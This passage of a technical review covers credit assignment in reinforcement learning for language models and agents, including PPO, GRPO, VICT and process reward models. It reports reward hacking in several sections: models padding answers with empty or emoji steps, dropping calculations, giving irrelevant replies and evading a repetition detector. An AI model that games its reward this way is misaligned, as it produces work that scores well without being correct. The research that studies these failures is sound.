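Shaping lowers both totals by 0.5, the potential of the starting state, but from step 2 onward its rewards are identical to RUDDER's. Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that shaping can remain very slow because it keeps the original reward. But with this potential, the last bonus is −1, which cancels the reward at the chest. Shaping probably did poorly in Trace-Back because the potentials were inexact or because of how the learner used them, not because of a limit of shaping itself.

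The two guarantees differ when the learner discounts. If one route returns 1 and another returns 1.5, both arriving at step 20, the second is better at any discount factor above 0. But if redistribution moves the first return to step 1 and the second to step 10, then at γ = 0.9 the first route is worth 1 and the second about 0.58, so the agent prefers the worse route. RUDDER's original experiments avoided this by not discounting. Corcoll and colleagues allow the learner to discount after redistribution, but their guarantee covers only the undiscounted total.

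A fixed total does rule out the problem in the bicycle example, because the agent cannot collect more than the episode's true return however often it goes around a loop. This holds for any kind of step, including the tokens of a language model's answer. Uniform redistribution, RRD and the Gaussian-process method lack this protection because they give a learned reward at each step and don't correct the total. In the table, uniform redistribution gives a total of 0.9 for a success and 0.1 for a failure. Adding RUDDER's final correction would restore the true totals, but the correction for any error in the learned rewards would again arrive as a single late reward.

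## Language models rewarded for the final answer

Reinforcement learning can treat a language model's answer as an episode. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the episode ends when the model produces an end marker. A program or a second model then scores the whole answer, and this score is the outcome reward. The earlier tokens usually get no reward. A process reward is instead a score for each intermediate step, such as a line in a calculation.

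For an agent that browses the web or repairs software, the episode is the whole run. In each turn the agent writes a message or command, and the environment responds, often unpredictably. Zhang estimates that an answer to a school mathematics problem takes about 500 tokens, and cites a software test in which agents averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The learning algorithm has to assign credit for the result among the turns and among the tokens within each turn.

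Training usually doesn't discount rewards (γ = 1), so a correct answer is worth the same at any length. The way the learning algorithm divides credit within an answer can still create a bias toward the end.

### A reward that fades within a hundred tokens

PPO gives each token an advantage, an estimate of how much better things turned out than the critic predicted. It adds up temporal-difference errors much as an eligibility trace does:

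Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The outcome reward appears only in the last error δ, so a token k places before the end receives a fraction λᵏ of the reward. At the usual λ of 0.95, this fraction is 60% ten tokens from the end, 8% at fifty and 0.6% at a hundred.

An accurate critic would make up for this. If a decisive step raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.3 to 0.9, the critic's prediction jumps at that step, which gets credit immediately, as in RUDDER. But the critic has to learn its predictions from the same late reward. If it is also trained with λ = 0.95, each round of updates carries most of the reward signal back only about 20 tokens, so a 10,000-token answer needs hundreds of rounds.

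Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance diagnosed this decay in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025). ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the working that a model writes before its answer.) They also found a second fault, which favours the beginning of the answer. The critic often starts as a copy of a reward model, a network trained to score complete answers, which tends to score unfinished ones lower. The critic's predictions therefore rise as the answer grows, and the resulting positive errors add up most for the early tokens. In their experiments, this made the answers shorter, and accuracy fell as soon as training began.

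The method, VC-PPO, first trains the critic on answers from a fixed policy until the critic's predictions are reasonable. During the main training, the critic uses λ = 1, so every token's target is the final reward. The policy keeps λ = 0.95 because noisy advantages harm the policy more than noisy targets harm the critic.

The test used an open model with 32 billion parameters and problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. PPO solved 5.6% of the problems, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. Results were similar with a policy λ of 0.95 or 0.99, but accuracy fell to 29.4% with λ = 1.

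These figures don't show how much of the damage came from the fading reward. A comparison run without separate λ values for the critic and the policy also scored 29.4% and matches the λ = 1 run on two other measures, so it probably used λ = 1 for both networks. A run with a pretrained critic and λ = 0.95 throughout would have isolated the effect, but none is reported.

*VAPO* (2025), a later ByteDance paper, adjusts the policy's λ to the answer's length l:

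λ = 1 − 1/(αl).

With α = 0.05, for example, λ is 0.95 for an answer of 400 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. In the longer answer, a token 100 places from the end receives 82% of the reward, compared with 0.6% if λ were 0.95. Halfway through either answer, the share is still below 0.01%, so the early steps still depend on the critic. VAPO scored 60.4 on the 2024 AIME problems, more than 10 points above earlier results with the same base model. It combines the new λ with several other changes, so the gain doesn't show how much the new λ contributed.

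### The same credit for every token

GRPO does without a critic. It samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each answer the advantage

A = (R − average R of the group)/(standard deviation of R in the group),

where R is the outcome reward. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. If two of eight answers are correct, each token in those two gets +1.73 and each token in the other six gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the group provides no signal.

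This removes the preference for late tokens, but a correct answer may contain a failed attempt that the model abandoned, and those tokens also get +1.73. Tokens in the sound first half of a wrong answer get −0.58. Such errors average out if useless tokens are equally common in right and wrong answers, but only with enough data. The noise is worse in an agent's run, where, as Zhang points out, dozens of correct actions are penalized as much as the single wrong tool call that came before them in the third turn.

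Even when every token in an answer gets the same credit, the amount can depend on the answer's length. Some programs average the update over each answer's tokens before averaging over the group, so each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. *VAPO* follows an earlier method, DAPO, in averaging over all the tokens in the batch at once, which removes this difference.

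A model also receives the full outcome reward when it reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists this as a common form of reward hacking, in which a model gets reward without doing what the designer wanted.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) directly compares uniform and discounted credit, using small recurrent networks instead of language models. The agent helps write a string of up to 32 zeros and ones, choosing about half of the symbols while the rest are random. In one task, it receives a reward of 1 only if the finished string has an even number of ones. In another, the string must form a binary number divisible by 3. Uniform credit, also called broadcast credit, gives the final reward to every step, while discounted credit gives earlier steps less of it. Allchin tested both schemes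 with PPO and with A2C, a simpler algorithm that also uses a critic.

The table shows success as a share of the best possible rate, averaged over five runs, with 95% intervals.

| Algorithm and credit | Even number of ones | Divisible by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| A2C, broadcast | 0.66 ± 0.04 | 0.51 ± 0.02 |
| A2C, discounted | 0.65 ± 0.07 | 0.66 ± 0.18 |
| PPO, broadcast | 0.79 ± 0.14 | 0.96 ± 0.08 |
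| PPO, discounted | 0.80 ± 0.11 | 0.80 ± 0.18 |

Neither discounted nor broadcast credit was better overall. On the divisibility task, discounting seemed to help A2C and hurt PPO, but the intervals overlap. The choice of algorithm mattered more. With five times as much training, A2C with broadcast credit reached 0.95 on the divisibility task but stayed at the level of random play on the other task.

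The discounting was also mild. At the study's usual γ of 0.99, the first of 32 symbols still receives 73% of the reward. With the same γ, the first token of a 10,000-token answer would receive almost none, so the experiment cannot show which scheme suits long answers.

A model can also fail to learn from a late reward because of the way the algorithm updates it. Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, left the credit at the level of whole answers and changed only the update. A small transformer had to reverse a sequence of ten tokens and received a reward only if all ten were right. For each question, the method samples eight answers and calculates a target share for each, in proportion to

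p · exp(u),

where p is the answer's current probability within the group and u its standardised score. It then trains the model toward these shares and stops pushing once the model reaches them. The new method got 7.4% of sequences wrong, compared with 50.4% for GRPO.

Kaddour's analysis of a simpler task suggests a reason. When the correct answer has a low probability p, GRPO's update shrinks roughly in proportion to √p, so most of the training goes to questions the model can already nearly solve. In a task with ten possible answers, a question with p = 0.1 had a weight of 0.33 under GRPO and 0.73 under the new method.

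### Dividing one score among the tokens

Models trained to please human readers usually get their outcome reward from a reward model. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) used an early method called Attention Based Credit (ABC) to divide the reward model's score among the tokens. A transformer's attention weights determine how much each token contributes to its internal calculations. If a token has 10% of the reward model's attention when the final score is computed, it receives 10% of that score.

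Researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write positive film reviews. With ABC, the model reached the best average reward of ordinary training in fewer than half as many steps. When the model had to write longer reviews, of up to 160 tokens, ordinary training became unstable and some runs failed. ABC prevented this, but so did spreading the score evenly across the tokens, which adds no information about which tokens matter. Part of ABC's benefit on long texts therefore comes from delivering the reward earlier.

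The shaping theorem does not apply to ABC, although Chan and colleagues present a proof that ABC is a form of potential-based shaping. Their potential depends on the final score, which later tokens determine, and it is not 0 at the end of the answer. Without discounting, ABC still leaves the best policy unchanged, because its rewards add up to a positive multiple of the original score. A more practical limit is that attention weights are never negative, so if an answer scores well despite one bad sentence, ABC rewards that sentence too.

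Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, remove this limit by scoring the unfinished answer after every token and paying each token the change in the score. If R(x, y₁…yₜ) is the reward model's score for question x and the first t tokens, then token t earns

R(x, y₁…yₜ) − R(x, y₁…yₜ₋₁).

This is RUDDER's rule with the reward model in place of a trained return predictor, so it needs no extra training. The rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the question alone, which the language model cannot influence.

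RED makes a difference because PPO's λ gives more weight to nearby rewards. If the learner instead credited each token with all the rewards that follow, without decay, those rewards would add up to the final score minus the score of the text before that token. The token has no effect on that earlier text, so on average the learner would get the same guidance as from a single reward at the end. RED's weak point is the score for unfinished text, which Yuan and colleagues found to be systematically too low.

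The table shows the average reward-model score on two tasks for two base models, LLaMA and Qwen2.5, each with about 7 billion parameters. A dash means the researchers did not report a result.

| Method | Questions, LLaMA | Questions, Qwen2.5 | Summaries, LLaMA | Summaries, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | −1.85 | −1.01 | −0.05 | −3.02 |
| PPO | 1.46 | 4.16 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
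| PPO with ABC | −0.43 | – | 0.15 | – |
| PPO with RED | 3.48 | 4.50 | 0.22 | 1.67 |

RED's advantage ranges from large to negligible. ABC did worse than plain PPO here, contrary to its original results. GPT-4, as a separate judge, preferred the RED-trained LLaMA to the starting model on 59.5% of the questions, and preferred the LLaMA trained with plain PPO to the starting model on 33.5%.

In one test with separate scores for helpfulness and harm, adding RED to another algorithm raised helpfulness from 1.33 to 2.27 but also raised harm from 0.85 to 2.05. The researchers say RED cannot accurately reward whole steps of reasoning, so they do not expect it to help much with mathematics or code.

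### Which turn of an agent's run mattered

Agents trained with GRPO have the same problem at the level of turns. GiGPO, a method from 2025, finds environment states that several runs of the same task reached and compares the actions taken there. If three runs reach the same closed drawer and only the agent that opens it succeeds, opening the drawer gets more credit than the alternatives. The comparison can mislead when two states look the same but the agents arrived with different knowledge.

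*VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the program that decides whether a run succeeded. These programs often check several facts, such as whether the agent booked a flight, chose the right route and stayed within the budget. VICT separates the checks and confirms that together they reproduce the original score. It then searches the record of the run for actions that changed, revealed or finalised one of the facts.

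VICT measures how much a check matters by recalculating the score with that check's result reversed. It then adds a correction, up to a fixed limit, to the advantage of the actions linked to that check. Actions without a recorded link keep the uniform credit from GRPO, and VICT makes no correction if the evidence is incomplete.

Li and colleagues tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agents completed.

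| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.1% | 5.2% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% |
| VICT | 91.0% | 81.7% |

VICT's largest gain over GRPO in ALFWorld was on tasks with two objects, where success rose from 53.5% to 89.8%. These tasks contain separate achievements that a single outcome reward does not credit separately. The method needs a success test that a programmer can split into separate checks, which rules out many tasks that only a person or another model can judge. It guarantees that a correction has a recorded link to a check, but not that the action caused the success.

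Zhang's survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, 56 of which propose ways to assign credit. Of these, 21 concern reasoning, 31 concern agents or a mixture of the two, and 4 concern several agents working together. Some methods sample many continuations from a given token to estimate its value. Others use Shapley values, a game-theory rule for dividing a joint payoff, or estimate how a finished run would have gone with a different action.

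The survey does not rank these methods, because the papers use different models, tasks and budgets. It says a sound test would require returning to the exact situation before an action, trying an alternative and comparing the results under the same conditions. Feeding the same text back into the model is not enough, because the environment may have changed, and even the model's hidden state may differ slightly.

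A record of past runs cannot always replace such a test. For example, one tool may always work while another works only when a server is running. If the agent happens to use the second tool only when the server is up, both tools have a perfect record, and a log that omits the server's status can't show which is better. Zhang proves that in cases like this, the same records can fit both an action that helps and one that harms. Of the 42 papers that Zhang examined in full, 32 propose ways to cope with intermediate steps that are hard to verify, and 19 address the difficulty of replaying a run.

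### Step scores that reward extra steps

A process reward model scores each step of an answer, usually by estimating the probability that the step is correct. Some of these models learn from human labels and others from automatic ones. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that has a model complete the solution eight times from each step and labels the step correct if any attempt reaches the right answer.

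This is a lenient test. If a mistake leaves a 10% chance of recovery on each attempt, the program still labels it correct 57% of the time. A step that leaves the chance of success unchanged passes as easily as a useful one.

Process reward models work well for choosing among finished answers. In *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), a model solved 42.4% of competition problems from MATH with a single attempt. Taking the most common of 1,024 answers raised this to 57.4%, and choosing the answer with the best step scores raised it to 62.6%. But the model that wrote the answers did not learn from the scores in that test. When a model is trained on the scores, it can learn to produce whatever scores highly.

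Reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so each extra step with a positive score makes an answer worth more, just as the circling bicycle earned reward on each forward stretch. Gao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the sum of the scores that a process reward model gave its steps, plus a reward for the correct answer. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the model wrote steps such as "Establish formula" and "Solve" that contained no calculation, then steps with only a single word or an emoji. The steps without calculation scored more than 0.9 each, some of the single-word or emoji steps scored 0.12 to 0.20, and the return for the whole answer reached 146. A correct answer earned only 5 in these experiments, which is less than the total for 42 empty steps at 0.12 each.

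The model solved 24.9% of the MATH test problems before this training and 30.6% after training with the outcome reward alone. When it was trained with the step scores as well, it solved 11.2% after the first pass through the data and then got worse. In a separate check, a fixed penalty per step and a correction for length each still gave some repetitive answers a higher return than the correct solution.

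### Clipping, differences and the lowest score

Gao and colleagues proposed two fixes. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with 0. Good steps then get a reward of 0 and doubtful ones get a penalty, so the model cannot increase its total reward by adding steps. If the threshold is too high, Clip penalizes even sound steps, and the model can increase that total by writing fewer of them.

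The second repair, Delta, pays each step its own score minus the next step's score. The last scored step before the final one keeps its full score, and the final step earns only the outcome reward. If the scores are q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on, the payments from step k onward add up to

(qₖ − qₖ₊₁) + (qₖ₊₁ − qₖ₊₂) + … = qₖ.

This is the reverse of a progress bonus, which would reward the new score minus the old one. Each step's credit now includes its own score but no later ones. The learner is therefore short-sighted about step scores, like the agents that did well with human praise, but still gives full weight to the final answer.

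Cheng and colleagues instead use a method called PURE to judge an answer by its worst step. The return is the worst step's score for every step up to and including that one, and 0 for later steps.

The table applies these rules to an answer with four steps before its final line, scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. In the second version, the model adds ten repeated steps that score 0.9 each. In the third, the second step is also wrong and scores 0.2. The figures are totals for the whole answer, excluding the outcome reward.

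| Rule | Original answer | With ten repeats | With repeats and a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 3.5 | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Clip, threshold 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Lowest score | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Under the sum, the padded wrong answer earns more than three times as much reward as the sound one. Under all three repairs, the repeats add no reward. The wrong step does not change Delta's total, but its own credit falls from 0.8 to 0.2, so training still discourages it.

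Delta may leave a small incentive to delay finishing an answer, because another intermediate step would receive a step score and ending the answer would not. The extra step lowers the reward for the step before it, but this reduction doesn't count against the decision to continue. Training nevertheless remained stable in the experiments.

The model solved 30.3% of the MATH problems with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both. The repairs prevented the collapse but improved on the outcome reward alone by less than one percentage point. Across six models, combining the two usually helped slightly.

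Cheng and colleagues trained a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters and averaged its accuracy over five tests. Before training, it averaged 39.5. When they summed the step scores, the model's training collapsed at training step 25, and its average fell to about 30 by training step 80. The model had learned to write plans, which scored well, and to leave out the calculations, where it might make mistakes.

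With the lowest step score as the only reward, the average was 49.3, close to the 48.3 from outcome rewards alone. Runs with step scores matched the accuracy of outcome rewards on MATH problems in about 30% as many training steps. Adding correct answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3, but most of that gain came from a single test, on which accuracy was 82.5% instead of 60%. On the other four tests, the averages for the three kinds of reward were between 45.3 and 46.0. With a general-purpose model of the same size, however, combining step scores with correct answers beat outcome rewards on four of the five tests.

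Taking the lowest score has the opposite effect and favors very short answers, because an additional step can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. After about 270 steps of training on process rewards alone, the model began to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The process reward model gave these high scores because it processes text from left to right and could not detect that no solution would follow. The occasional correct answers in the combined version prevented this.

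*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, gives another formula with the same tendency. The reward for each step is the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct, so it is never positive. A hundred steps that are each 98% likely to be correct add up to −2.0, about the same as a single step with a 13% chance of being correct. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that models trained on mathematics produced either many correct but unnecessary steps or very few steps, without better answers in either case.

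Correct final answers are not a complete safeguard either. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards while keeping the correct answers. After 360 steps, some answers that the checking program accepted as correct were long and highly repetitive. The outcome reward credited every repeated token, and training collapsed within five updates. Withholding the reward from answers that a repetition detector flagged helped little, because the model learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

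### What the laboratories report

Laboratories' reports from 2025 mostly describe outcome rewards. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO and a reward for correct answers, and its report lists process reward models among the unsuccessful attempts, according to Cheng and colleagues. ByteDance also used outcome rewards in VC-PPO, giving 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one without checking the working. Yuan and colleagues report that the company used the method on an internal model, which scored 74 on AIME.

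Other projects have combined several signals. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5-Math mathematics models partly with a learned estimate of whether the whole answer was correct. Gao and colleagues tested such an estimate alongside the true outcome reward and found no benefit, presumably because the estimate adds nothing when the training program can check the answer. Posterior-GRPO, a method for training models to write code, makes the process reward depend on the result of running the code, so good-looking reasoning cannot earn a reward by itself.
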